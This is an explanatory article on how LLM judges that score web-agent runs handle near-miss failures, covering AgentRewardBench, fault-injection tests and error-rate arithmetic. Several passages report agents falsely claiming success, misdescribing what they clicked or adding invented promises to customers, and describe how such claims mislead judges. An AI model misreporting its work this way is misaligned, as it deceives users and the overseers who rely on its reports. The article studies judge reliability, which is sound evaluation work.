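# Near-miss trajectories for testing and training web agent reward models

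## What a near miss is and how a judge can get it wrong

A web agent is a program, built on a large language model, that operates a web browser to carry out a task described in ordinary language. It reads the page, clicks, types and scrolls, then declares that it has finished. Developers train such agents partly by trial and error. The agent attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the behaviour behind high-scoring attempts more likely. Increasingly, the score comes from a second model, a judge, which reads the instruction and the record of the attempt and decides whether the agent did the task. A judge serves as a reward model when developers use its verdicts to train agents or to select which attempts to keep.

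Judges have particular trouble with attempts that are almost right. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a rain jacket in size M for under $80, delivered by 14 June. In a successful run, the agent searches a shop for rain jackets, opens one that costs $72, selects size M, picks a delivery option that promises arrival on 12 June, pays, and reports the order. Three other runs on the same site each break a single requirement, meaning one checkable condition in the instruction. In the first, the agent leaves the size menu on its default and orders a size L. In the second, it takes the cheaper delivery option, and the jacket arrives on 15 June. In the third, it buys a jacket for $84. All three runs visit much the same pages as the successful one and end on the same kind of confirmation screen.

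A near-miss trajectory is a failed run that resembles a success and breaks only one or a few requirements. Researchers now produce near misses on purpose to test and train judges. It is less clear whether a judge that learns to reject near misses also starts to reject successful runs.

### What the judge reads, and why there is a judge at all

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) defines a web trajectory as an alternating sequence of observations and actions that ends with an observation. Each action comes with the agent's written reasoning for choosing it. Each observation contains a screenshot, the page's Document Object Model (the browser's internal tree of page elements) and an accessibility tree, a plainer text outline derived from that model. One step of the jacket run might consist of a picture of the product page, a sentence such as "the user wants size M, so I will open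 the size menu", and a click.

Judges usually see only part of a run. In the standard set-up of *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a judge receives the text of every thought and action but only the last five screenshots of a run that can last 100 steps. If a delivery date appeared on a product page ten screens before the end, the judge has only the agent's own account of it, which can be misleading. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. It put the right box in the cart and stopped, but the judge credited it with a purchase.

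A program could avoid this where researchers control the website. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), each task comes with code that inspects the site's state at the end of the run and returns a reward of 1 or 0. For the jacket, the code would look up the order and compare its size, price and delivery date with the instruction. Nobody outside a real shop can run that check on the shop's database. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on live websites and uses a judge because open-ended tasks often lack reliable rules for verification. *Weblica* (2026) and *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) give much the same reason. With old recordings, as Sun and colleagues point out, no live environment remains for a program to inspect.

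Human labels are accurate but slow to produce. Sun and colleagues spent roughly 800 hours labeling 1,019 trajectories, with three annotators per trajectory and a review of disagreements. A typical training run in Yang and colleagues' work calls the judge 43,200 times, at a cost of about $545. Human annotators working at the same pace as Sun and colleagues' would need about 34,000 hours to produce that many verdicts.

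Checking programs also make mistakes. Lù and colleagues cite a rule that required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and so failed an agent that gave the same answer in a full sentence. A judge that reads only a record cannot assess what the record leaves out. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, give the example of a saved file's contents, and train a judge that can request further checks in the live environment before it decides.

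The judge's errors directly affect training. Yang and colleagues use group-relative policy optimisation, in which the agent attempts the same task several times. Each attempt's reward, minus the group's average and divided by the group's standard deviation, determines how strongly training makes the agent more or less likely to repeat what it did. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the jacket task and two succeed, but the judge gives a reward of 1 to the size L order as well as to both successes, and 0 to the rest. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each accepted run gets a weight of +1.29 and each rejected run −0.77. Training therefore reinforces the size L order as strongly as the two correct ones. If the judge had instead rejected one of the successes, that run would have received a negative weight, and training would have steered the agent away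 from doing the task properly.

### Three ways to make a near miss

Ordinary agent runs contain near misses, but they are mixed in with every other kind of failure, and someone has to find and label them. To get many near misses, researchers therefore edit the record of a successful run, keep the run and edit the instruction, or add an almost-right item to a website and let an agent choose it.

Editing the record gives the most control. The researcher changes one thing in a successful run, the clean parent, and so knows where the error is. In the jacket example, the researcher could change the action "select M" to "select L". But a web trajectory also contains screenshots, and the confirmation screenshot would still show a jacket in size M. A judge might reject the run because the action conflicts with the screenshot, without comparing the size with the instruction. It might also rely on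 the screenshot and accept the run, which would be hard to call a mistake.

Researchers who work with text-based tools can fix much of this. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) edits one step of a simulated customer-service run and replays the edited calls in a fresh copy of the environment, so all of the environment's responses are genuine. However, the closing reply to the customer kept its original wording. In 75 of 300 faulty runs, it stated the authorised refund although the agent had refunded the full order total, which gives a judge that reads the steps a second clue to the fault. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) places errors in runs of agents that work on medical records. It repeats altered lookups on a fresh server and updates the final answer if that answer mentions an altered value.

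Replay is much harder on a live shop, where stock and delivery dates change by the hour. Wang and colleagues warn that even in test environments a repeated run may not reach the same end state, and that identical screenshots can hide different states. An alternative is to change only what the agent wrote and keep the tool outputs as they were. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) creates some of its failures this way, and discards any edit that contradicts the recorded outputs unintentionally, changes the user's request, or can be spotted by its format or length.

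An edit can also leave the run successful. If the researcher raises the jacket's price from $72 to $78, or moves its arrival from 12 June to 13 June, the run still satisfies the instruction. An edited run labeled "failure" that still does what the user asked is an invalid negative. Testing on it counts a correct judge as wrong, and training on it teaches the judge to reject successes. Some cases are arguable. If the edit adds a $10 delivery charge to the $72 jacket, the purchase is still "under $80" only if the user meant the limit to exclude delivery.

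Editing the instruction instead of the run avoids contradictions between the text and the screenshots, because both stay unchanged. The successful run, with its size M jacket due on 12 June, becomes a failure if the instruction asks for size L or for delivery by 11 June. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a vision-language model that reads part of a successful run and writes an instruction that would be plausible on the same screens but that the run does not fulfil.

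The main danger here is an invalid negative, where the run happens to satisfy the new instruction. A new limit of "under $75" sounds stricter, but the $72 jacket meets it. Song and colleagues checked their examples by hand and report that all of them passed, but those examples were a selected subset, so the result does not show how often the model writes an instruction that the run already satisfies. The agent's reasoning can also give away the answer. If the agent wrote "the user wants size M" and the instruction now asks for L, a judge can spot the mismatch without looking at the purchase. Song and colleagues' judge cannot use this clue because it is given only the screens, not the agent's text.

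One way to get a real near miss is to plant an almost-right item that an agent may choose by mistake. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) introduces ten websites and 1,800 tasks in which exactly one item satisfies the instruction. Many tasks also contain decoys that match the target on the results page (same title, price and category, for instance) and differ only in something the agent must open the item to see, such as the seller or the delivery policy. A jacket version would offer several identical-looking jackets at $72, only one of which would arrive by 14 June. If an agent orders the wrong one, the screenshots, actions and reasoning in the record all come from the same run, and the item it chose determines the label.

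This realism requires building the sites and running an agent for every example, and a run may not produce a near miss. The strongest of the six agents that Chung and colleagues test completes 85.3% of the tasks, so a hundred of its runs would yield about fifteen failures, and some of those would not be near misses. A planted near miss also isn't derived from a successful run. To compare it with a success, the researcher needs a separate successful run on the same task, which may differ from it in many other ways.

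### Counting a judge's errors

A judge can be wrong in two directions. It makes a false acceptance when it calls a failed run a success, and a false rejection when it calls a successful run a failure. Suppose a judge reads 200 runs of shopping tasks, half of them successful, with these invented results:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Run succeeded | 90 | 10 (false rejections) | 100 |
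| Run failed | 20 (false acceptances) | 80 | 100 |

Success recall is the share of successful runs that the judge accepts, here 90%. Fail recall is the share of failed runs that it rejects, here 80%, so the false-acceptance rate is 20%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two recalls, 85%. Precision is the share of accepted runs that succeeded, here 90 of 110, or about 82%.

Lù and colleagues use precision as their main measure because it shows how clean the accepted runs are, which matters to anyone who trains an agent on them. They write that, since no judge in their test exceeds 70% precision, 30% of trajectories are wrongly marked as successful. This is easy to misread, because the 30% is a share of the accepted trajectories only. The number of failed runs the judge accepts can't be calculated from precision alone.

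It does follow from precision together with two other quantities. Let *s* be the share of runs that succeeded, *R* the success recall and *P* the precision. Out of *N* runs, *sN* succeeded, and the judge accepts *sRN* of those. Since these make up a fraction *P* of everything it accepts, it must also have accepted *sRN*(1 − *P*)/*P* failures. There are (1 − *s*)*N* failures altogether, and dividing by that number gives

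false-acceptance rate = *sR*(1 − *P*) / (*P*(1 − *s*)).

A judge with 70% precision and 80% success recall has a false-acceptance rate of about 34% if half the runs in its test succeeded (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.7 × 0.5)), but only about 11% if a quarter did. Two judges with the same precision and success recall may therefore differ threefold in the share of failed runs they accept, if their tests contained different proportions of successes.

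The dependence also runs the other way. Take the judge from the table, with its success recall of 90% and false-acceptance rate of 20%, and give it 1,000 runs from agents of varying skill:

| Share of runs that succeeded | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 720 | 40 | 95% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| 10% | 90 | 180 | 33% |

The judge is the same in every row, but with a weak agent or hard tasks, two out of every three runs it rewards are failures. The two recalls do not depend on the share of successes in this way, so Mohammadi prioritizes the equivalent measures over precision.

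They do depend on what kind of failures the test contains. A judge may easily reject a run that got stuck at the login page and still accept the one with the size L jacket. Suppose a quarter of all failures are near misses, and the judge accepts 65% of those and 5% of the rest. Its overall false-acceptance rate is then 20%, as in the table, which hides how often it accepts near misses. As training removes the agent's cruder mistakes, near misses make up more of the remaining failures. If only near misses were left and half of all runs succeeded, the judge's precision would be 58% instead of 82%. It is therefore useful to test judges on near misses separately.

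### Why a test made only of failures is not enough

Counting how many near misses a judge rejects measures only fail recall, so a judge that rejects every run gets a perfect score. Ghafouri likewise notes that measuring only the detection of faulty runs "credits a judge that flags everything". One small model in Mohammadi's study flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 correct ones. Mohammadi exposes this pattern with paired discrimination, the flag rate on edited runs minus the flag rate on their clean parents.

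A judge that rejects every run can still score well on plain accuracy when the test set includes a few successes. The hard subset in Sun and colleagues' benchmark has about 30% successes and 70% failures, so a judge that always answers "failure" would be right about 70% of the time, level with the best model they tested. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of its success recall and fail recall, would be only 50%, because its fail recall is 100% and its success recall is zero. Any judge that ignores what it reads also gets 50%. If it accepts runs at random with probability *q*, its success recall is *q* and its fail recall is 1 − *q*, which average to one half.

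The successes in a test also have to resemble the failures in other respects. Failed runs in Sun and colleagues' data are much longer than successful ones, so a judge could do better than chance just by rejecting long runs. Pairing each near miss with the successful run it was edited from removes most such differences, but the judge may then learn to detect the edit instead of the error. To check for that, Ghafouri includes 60 runs with harmless edits, such as reordered fields or a trailing zero on a number, which a good judge should accept.

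A judge that has only become stricter can appear better at telling successes from failures. In the earlier example, the agent succeeds in 100 of 1,000 runs. If training on near misses cuts the judge's false-acceptance rate from 20% to 5% but also lowers its success recall from 90% to 50%, the judge accepts 50 successes and 45 failures. Its precision rises from 33% to 53%, but its balanced accuracy falls from 85% to 72.5% because it now rejects half of the successful runs.

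## AgentRewardBench: expert labels against model judges

AgentRewardBench (Lù et al., 2025) was the first benchmark built to test judges on web agents' runs. Its near misses arose naturally in the runs of four agents, as nobody edited the runs or planted decoys on the websites. Newer models have since replaced the ones it scored, but researchers still test judges on the same runs.

### The runs and their labels

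The 1,302 trajectories come from 351 tasks in five existing benchmarks. WebArena (100 tasks) runs its own versions of everyday sites, such as a shop, a forum and a map. VisualWebArena (100) adds tasks that depend on images, such as buying the TV with the widest bezel. AssistantBench (33) has the agent look up information on the live web. WorkArena (18) and WorkArena++ (100) use ServiceNow, a platform for office workflows, and each WorkArena++ task combines several smaller ones. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.3. VisualWebArena has no Llama 3.3 trajectories because that model cannot read images.

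Six experts who research web agents read the screenshots, actions and reasoning of these runs. For each run, they labelled whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it did anything unnecessary that could have unintended side effects (such as buying products nobody asked for), and whether it repeated the same actions without making progress. Success and side effects are separate labels, so a run in which the agent orders the right jacket and an unrequested pair of gloves can receive both. As a check, a second annotator labelled the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs and agreed with the first about success in 89.3% of them.

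Lù and colleagues set aside 196 runs for development and tested 12 judges on the other 1,106. In nine of the judges, a model receives the instruction, the agent's actions and reasoning, and the last page of the run as either an accessibility tree or a screenshot, and it answers all the questions at once. Two judges follow an earlier method, Agent Eval Refine (AER), in which GPT-4o reads much the same material, with the last page as a screenshot or a written caption. The twelfth, NNetNav, reads a summary of how the page changed over the run and gives a rating from 1 to 5, where 4 or 5 counts as a success.

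### What 70% precision means

The table compares four of the judges with the checking programs that the five benchmarks use officially.

| Judge | Precision | Success recall | False-acceptance rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% | 13% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% | 18% | 86% |
| AER, screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% | 12% | 80% |
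| NNetNav | 52.5% | 82.4% | 27% | 78% |
| Rule-based checkers | 83.8% | 55.9% | 4% | 76% |

AgentRewardBench reports the first two columns. The other two depend on how many test runs succeeded, which can be calculated from the success rates the paper gives for each agent on each benchmark. Those rates imply 295 successes in 1,106 runs, or 26.7%. The GPT-4o judge accepted 245 of the 295. At 69.8% precision, it must have accepted 351 runs in total, so 106 of them were failures. The test set had 811 failures, so the false-acceptance rate was 13%, less than half the 30% error rate among accepted runs that the paper stresses.

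The judge's precision is low partly because the agents failed most of their runs. If half of the runs had succeeded and the judge had accepted successes and failures at the same rates as it did here, its precision would have been 86%.

Precision can also mislead when used to compare a judge's leniency across benchmarks. The GPT-4o judge accepted 45 of 191 failed runs on WebArena (24%) and only 17 of 296 on WorkArena++ (6%), yet its precision was 70.2% on WebArena and 63.0% on WorkArena++. Its precision was lower on WorkArena++ because only 52 of the 348 runs there succeeded, and it accepted 29 of those.

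The judges probably accept near misses more often than even their false-acceptance rate suggests, because most of the failures are cruder. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) sorted all 1,302 runs by how they ended. The agent ran out of steps in 707 runs, of which 663 failed. Those 663 make up 70% of all failures, and many presumably ended mid-task. The agent chose to stop in only 283 failed runs, and near misses are more likely to be among these.

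If the test runs have the same proportions, about 243 of their 811 failures ended this way. If all 106 of the GPT-4o judge's false acceptances were among those 243, it accepted 44% of them, compared with 13% of all failures. The 44% is an upper limit, since some of the 106 may be runs that ran out of steps.

By the same counts, a judge could reach a balanced accuracy of 79% over the full 1,302 runs without checking any requirement. It would only have to accept every run that the agent ended itself and reject every run that hit the step limit. Its success recall would be 88% and its false-acceptance rate 30%. NNetNav, which reads a summary of the whole run, had a balanced accuracy of 78% on the test portion.

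A judge can make many mistakes and still be useful as a filter. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, had Gemini 3 Pro attempt 3,000 web tasks, then had the same model judge the runs using hints about what a correct result should look like. A smaller model trained on the 2,322 runs that the judge accepted completed 41.5% of WebArena's test tasks, compared with 37.0% when trained on nearly all the runs without the filter. Lù and Reddy did not measure the judge's false positives against human labels, so the number of near misses left in the filtered data is unknown.

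### How judges come to accept failures

Lù and colleagues describe four kinds of mistakes that GPT-4o judges make and give an example of each. They do not count how often each kind occurs.

In the cereal case described earlier, the judge missed part of the instruction. The user had asked for a purchase, but the agent stopped at the cart. The judge wrote that the agent had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal. The agent had not misled the judge about the purchase, since its closing message claimed only that it had found the cereal and named the box. This is a near miss in the strict sense because the product meets every condition and only the purchase is missing.

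Another user asked for the product page of the item in the second row and second column of a listing. The agent opened the second item in the first row, an energy drink, and wrote in its reasoning that it was in the second row and second column. The judge had no screenshots and accepted this description. This is also a near miss, because the agent opened a product page from the right listing and got only the item's position wrong. Lù and colleagues attribute the judge's error to the missing screenshots. However, a screenshot of the last page alone would not have helped much, because it would show the energy drink's page and not the grid.

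A third agent had to find the minimum travel time by car from an animal shelter in Pittsburgh to Schenley Park. It carried out all the steps needed to find the time, which was on the screen, but then reported that the task was impossible. The judge noted that the time was visible and accepted the run. This is also a near miss, because the only step the agent missed was giving the user the answer.

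The remaining case is harder to classify. On WorkArena++, an agent repeatedly failed to filter a list by a unique ID, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. This part of the run resembles a success only in the agent's account. Whether the whole run was a near miss depends on how much of the larger task the agent had completed, which Lù and colleagues do not describe.

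In two of the four cases, the judge accepted a false statement that the agent had written. An experiment with GPT-4o mini as the judge suggests that judges rely heavily on the agent's text. With a screenshot of the last page, its precision was 64.5% and its success recall was 78.3%. With only the agent's actions and reasoning, and no view of the page, its precision was 60.7% and its recall was 73.9%. Adding the accessibility tree to the screenshot raised recall to 81.7% but lowered precision to 62.1%.

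The GPT-4o judge with the accessibility tree was lenient about success but harsh about side effects, even though it judged both in the same responses. It reported side effects in roughly 860 of the 1,106 test runs, and the experts agreed in fewer than 70 of those.

### Rule-based checkers that reject successes

The benchmarks' own checking programs make the opposite error. They rejected 130 of the 295 runs that the experts called successful, but accepted only 32 of the 811 failed runs. One reason for the rejections is that some rules require exact wording, as in the Acadia National Park example.

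If the rules were equally harsh on every agent, they would understate success rates but still rank the agents correctly. The overall success rates show that they are not:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 38.0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 35.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 31.7% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.0% | 17.5% | 13.3% |

On WebArena, the experts gave GPT-4o a success rate of 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%, while the rules gave them 25.6% and 29.5%, reversing their order. An agent that tends to answer in full sentences would lose more under an exact-match rule than one that answers in a word or two, but AgentRewardBench does not test whether this explains the gap. The lenient GPT-4o judge ranks the two agents in the same order as the experts, but it inflates Qwen2.5-VL's rate by more than nine points, which hides most of the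 difference between them.

If developers used such a rule as a reward, training would favour the expected wording, and the agent would appear unable to do any task on which it never used that wording.

Rule-based checks need not reject many successful runs, however. On the basic WorkArena tasks, the rules accepted 34 of 37 successful runs and no failed ones. On WorkArena++, which uses the same platform for longer tasks, they accepted only 20 of 52 successful runs.

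### Errors in the expert labels

All these figures treat the experts' labels as correct. Rosset and colleagues, who were developing their own judge, the Universal Verifier, had an expert check 30 runs that the benchmark labels as successful. The expert judged that 8 of them (27%) had failed.

One of the eight is a near miss. The task was to open the item whose picture is a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened a listing for a spring mattress whose picture was a phone screenshot. The original annotator had accepted the trajectory.

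The audit is small and its sample is not representative. Rosset and colleagues drew the 30 runs at random from what they call high-quality runs, which the agent had ended within its step budget and the annotators had labelled successful. They do not explain what else made a run high-quality. With only 30 runs, the 95% confidence interval around 27% is about 14% to 44%. Rosset and colleagues call the 27% a false positive rate, but it is a share of the runs marked as successes, like the GPT-4o judge's 30% error. Nobody checked the runs labelled as failures, so we cannot tell from the audit how often the annotators were too harsh.

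Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of success. The expert applied the guidelines that Rosset and colleagues wrote for their judge, under which an unrequested side effect normally makes a run a failure. Lù and colleagues record side effects separately from success. An agent that bought the right jacket and an unwanted pair of gloves could therefore fail under the first set of guidelines and pass under the second. This difference doesn't explain the mattress case, in which the agent opened the wrong item.

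If the 27% held for all the runs labelled successful, a perfect judge would accept only 73% of them, and the benchmark would count the rest as false rejections. The labels would therefore penalise judges that are good at spotting near misses, and the rule-based checkers may wrongly reject somewhat fewer successful runs than their 55.9% recall suggests.

### Newer judges on the same runs

More recent judges tend to be strict on these runs, whereas the GPT-4o judge was lenient. An early example is WebJudge, from *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025). It lists the key requirements of the task, picks out the screenshots that seem relevant, and decides from these and the agent's actions. It does not use the agent's reasoning or final response, because Xue and colleagues found that final responses often contain false claims. Running on OpenAI's o4-mini, it reached 82.0% precision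 on AgentRewardBench but 47.8% success recall, similar to the rule-based checkers. Xue and colleagues call its criteria overly strict.

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested current models on 292 of the benchmark's runs. The recalls he reports imply that 92 of these were successes, from which the false-acceptance rates follow:

| Judge | Precision | Success recall | False-acceptance rate |
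|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.3% | 54.3% | 3.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 2.0% |
| Kev-4B | 65.3% | 88.0% | 21.5% |

Kev-4B is a small model that returns a probability for each question without writing any text. It behaves much like the 2025 judges. The three larger models wrongly accept few failures but reject between a third and two-thirds of successes. The comparison with the 2025 scores is approximate, because Subramanian used a smaller set of runs and had the larger models give just a verdict and a probability.

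Much of the strictness may come from the threshold for acceptance. Each judge gave a probability that the run had succeeded, and Subramanian counted anything above 0.5 as an acceptance. For a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one failed run, Opus 5.5 gives the successful run the higher probability 93% of the time, the best result of any judge he tested. Kev-4B does so 89% of the time. Opus 5.5 is therefore better at telling successes from failures, even though it rejects far more successes at this threshold. With a lower threshold, it would accept more successes but also some more failures.

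Errors in the labels could account for another part. If 27% of the 92 labelled successes were really failures, a correct judge would reject about 25 of them. Opus 5.5 rejected 42, so even if it was right about all 25, it also rejected 17 of the 67 genuine successes, or one in four. The same calculation gives about one in ten for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and about half for Haiku 5.5.

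## One fault placed in a correct run: trajectory-judge

In September 2026, Mohammadi simulated a small workplace and had a program insert the faults, so every label is exact. This avoids the labelling mistakes that affect AgentRewardBench. The test involves no websites, but it shows how a judge can seem to catch faults it cannot see.

### The support desk and its six faults

The setting is the support desk of an online retailer. A customer wants a refund, and the agent has seven tools for jobs such as looking up an order or issuing a payment. A written procedure requires it to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and check that the order is eligible. It must then refund exactly the authorised amount, or escalate the case if no refund is due. Its reply to the customer may claim only what the records support.

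The agent is a fixed script that follows this procedure in six steps. An automatic check confirms that its runs, called clean parents, break no rule and end correctly. A second program then inserts a fault by editing one step of a clean parent, so the fault's location and type are known. The desk doesn't enforce the procedure, so the payment tool issues a refund even if the agent never checked eligibility.

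The judges read 400 runs, of which 100 are clean and 50 contain each of these faults:

| Fault | What the program changes | Outcome still correct? | Reply changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Yes | No |
| Invented argument | It requests the policy for a product code that does not exist | Yes | No |
| Skipped check | It refunds the order total without checking eligibility | Only if a full refund was due | No |
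| Ignored observation | It refunds the order total despite a restocking fee | No | No |
| Early stop | It sends a holding message and never refunds or escalates | No | Yes |
| Invented promise | It adds a false sentence to the reply | Yes | Yes |

The outcome here is the refund or escalation, regardless of what the agent's reply says. Mohammadi calls the 125 faults that make the outcome wrong "loud" and the 175 that leave it correct "silent". The ignored observation is the fault most like a shopping near miss, because the agent gets one value wrong and does everything else properly, as with the $84 jacket. With a silent fault, the customer still gets the right refund, and the run counts as a failure only because the task includes following the procedure or replying truthfully.

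### Faults that the judge could not see

The main judge is Qwen2.5 14B, an open model. In the first setup, it read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged 34% of the wrong-tool runs, 34% of those with an invented argument, 74% of those with a skipped check and 76% of those with an ignored observation.

The judge detected none of the four faults, although these figures suggest that it catches most wrong refunds and misses many procedural slips. None of the faults changes the reply, so the judge received exactly the same text for a faulty run as for its clean parent. In all 151 such pairs where it judged both runs, it gave both the same verdict, flagging the correct run whenever it flagged the faulty one.

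The percentages differ because the faults occur in different kinds of cases. The judge flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund and 10 of 17 that ended in a refund minus a restocking fee. It flagged none of the 50 clean runs that escalated because the refund window had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. The program can insert a skipped check or an ignored observation only where a refund is due, and the judge flags most runs there, even clean ones.

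Paired discrimination removes this effect. If *n* is the number of pairs of a faulty run and its clean parent, *a* the number in which the judge flags only the faulty run and *b* the number in which it flags only the parent, then

paired discrimination = (*a* − *b*) / *n*.

Take the invented promise, which does change the reply. Mohammadi's results imply these counts for the judge that read only the reply:

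| | Parent flagged | Parent accepted | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faulty run flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Faulty run accepted | 2 | 23 | 25 |
| Total | 17 | 33 | 50 |

The judge flagged 25 of the 50 faulty runs, a fail recall of 50%, and 17 of their 50 parents, or 34%. It flagged only the faulty run in 10 pairs and only the parent in 2, so its paired discrimination is (10 − 2)/50 = +0.16, the difference between the two rates. The 15 pairs in which it flagged both runs add to its recall but not to its paired discrimination. For the wrong-tool fault, it flagged 17 faulty runs and the same 17 parents, so its paired discrimination is zero.

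If each faulty run has one parent, balanced accuracy is (1 + paired discrimination)/2, so a paired discrimination of +0.16 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 58%. The pairing ensures that the successes and failures come from the same cases. Neither measure shows whether a judge tends to flag correct runs or miss faulty ones. A judge that flags 95% of near misses and 45% of their parents has the same paired discrimination, +0.50, as one that flags 55% and 5%, but as a reward model the first would reject nearly half of the successful runs.

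Flag rates split by outcome were also misleading without the pairing. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that broke the outcome and 45% of the others, which made it look good at catching serious errors. But its paired discrimination was only +0.39 on the first group and +0.05 on the second.

### Checking each step

Mohammadi then gave the same model the whole run and told it to check each step against the procedure. It flagged all 200 faults of the four types that leave the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs, which gives a paired discrimination of +1.00.

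A hundred clean runs cannot rule out a low rate of false rejections. The upper 95% confidence limit is 3.6%, or about one successful run in 28. A rate that high would do little harm in a reward model, but it would matter to a company that monitors mostly correct runs. If 5% of runs were faulty and the true false rejection rate were 3.6%, only 55% of the judge's flags would be right.

The judge had received both more evidence and a new instruction. To separate the two, Mohammadi tested all four combinations in October, this time with 141 clean runs so that every fault had its parent:

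| What the judge read | What it had to do | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, reply changed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | +0.46 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.49 |
| Whole run | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 |
| Whole run | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 |

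When the judge saw the whole run, it stopped flagging clean runs under either instruction and caught far more faults. Its earlier false rejections therefore seem to have come from missing evidence. The instruction mattered mainly for faults that did not affect the money. When told to judge the reply, the judge still flagged all 100 refunds made without the check or for the wrong amount, but only 32 of 50 runs with an invented argument and 6 of 50 with the wrong tool.

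A judge can perform badly even when it is given the whole run. The small model mentioned earlier had the same evidence and step-checking prompt, but it flagged almost every run. The 14B model also had a persistent weakness: it flagged only 9 of the 50 invented promises. The program draws these from four fixed sentences. The judge caught the one about an apology voucher all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the records. The judge checked all six steps, found nothing wrong and accepted the run with a stated confidence of 92%. Taking a majority vote of three verdicts tripled the computation and did not help, because all three samples shared most of the misses.

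The prompt also made the test easier than it looks, because it describes all six fault types, and a judge of real runs has no such list of the errors it will meet. The prompt's example of a wrong tool is the exact edit that the program makes, which replaces the policy lookup with a second lookup of the order.

### How far this carries over to websites

The step-checking judge did worse in Mohammadi's own check with a real agent. Qwen2.5 14B, the same model as the judge, handled 60 support-desk cases. A rule-based checker and an outcome check found faults in 13, all of them early stops. The judge flagged only 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops made by the program. The seven it missed ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution, whereas the program always inserts a holding message, which is easier to recognise as unfinished.

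The judge also flagged 4 of the 47 runs that passed the checks. All four repeated a tool call. The numbers are small, and some of the four may contain real faults, because the checks cannot detect wrong tools or invented promises. But agents often repeat steps on websites. An agent may open the wrong jacket, go back, and still get the user the right one. The judge is prompted to count a right answer reached the wrong way as a failure. That may suit a refund desk with a mandatory procedure, but on a shopping site it could lead the judge to reject successful runs.

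The clean runs cannot reveal this problem because they all follow the same script. Mohammadi wrote a rule that accepts only the script's exact sequence of calls. It catches all 50 wrong-tool faults and flags no clean run. But it also flags 27 of the 47 real agent runs that passed the checks, mostly because the agent escalated the same case more than once.

The evidence is also much easier to read than on a website. Each run has at most six short text steps, and one of them gives the authorised refund as a number. A judge of the jacket purchase has to find the size and delivery date in screenshots, and may not receive the right ones. The support desk results are therefore good evidence that a judge can be strict without being harsh when it has an explicit procedure and everything it needs in plain text. They are of little help in predicting the rates on live sites.

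Ghafouri's test on medical records is closer to the case of a wrong size or date, because many of its 416 faulty runs contain one wrong value. Six judges read the full runs and checked each step. Their paired discrimination averaged between +0.83 and +0.93 for wrong patients, doses, units and medical codes, and they flagged 6% of the correct runs. More evidence again reduced both kinds of error. Judges that saw the agent's tool calls without the server's responses flagged 39% of correct runs, and adding the responses cut this to 7%. Paired discrimination on faults that left the answer unchanged also rose, from +0.46 to +0.81.

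The hardest faults for these judges were false reports of what the records contained, with a paired discrimination of only +0.45. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the judges raised that score by 0.18, which is further evidence that an agent's own account can mislead a judge. Ghafouri also read 40 explanations from judges that had called a faulty run safe. In nine of them, the judge noted that the reported value contradicted the record but accepted the run anyway, so better evidence would not have corrected those verdicts.

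The wrong doses in this test were ten times too high or too low, so a judge that scores well on them may still miss a jacket that is $4 over budget. In *GoldiBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use photo-editing software, the error was smaller. A judge that looked at the image passed 76% of the results when the edit had only half the required strength. Strength is harder to judge from an image than a price is from a receipt, but both errors involve the right operation and the wrong amount.

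### Nine edits from BabelJudge

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) offers a wider set of nine edits for damaging a correct run. Five alter the agent's tool calls by changing an argument's value, swapping one tool's name for another, inserting a call to an invented tool, removing a required argument or adding a nonsense one. The other four drop an intermediate step, corrupt a tool's result, cut the run off halfway or pad it with repeated steps.

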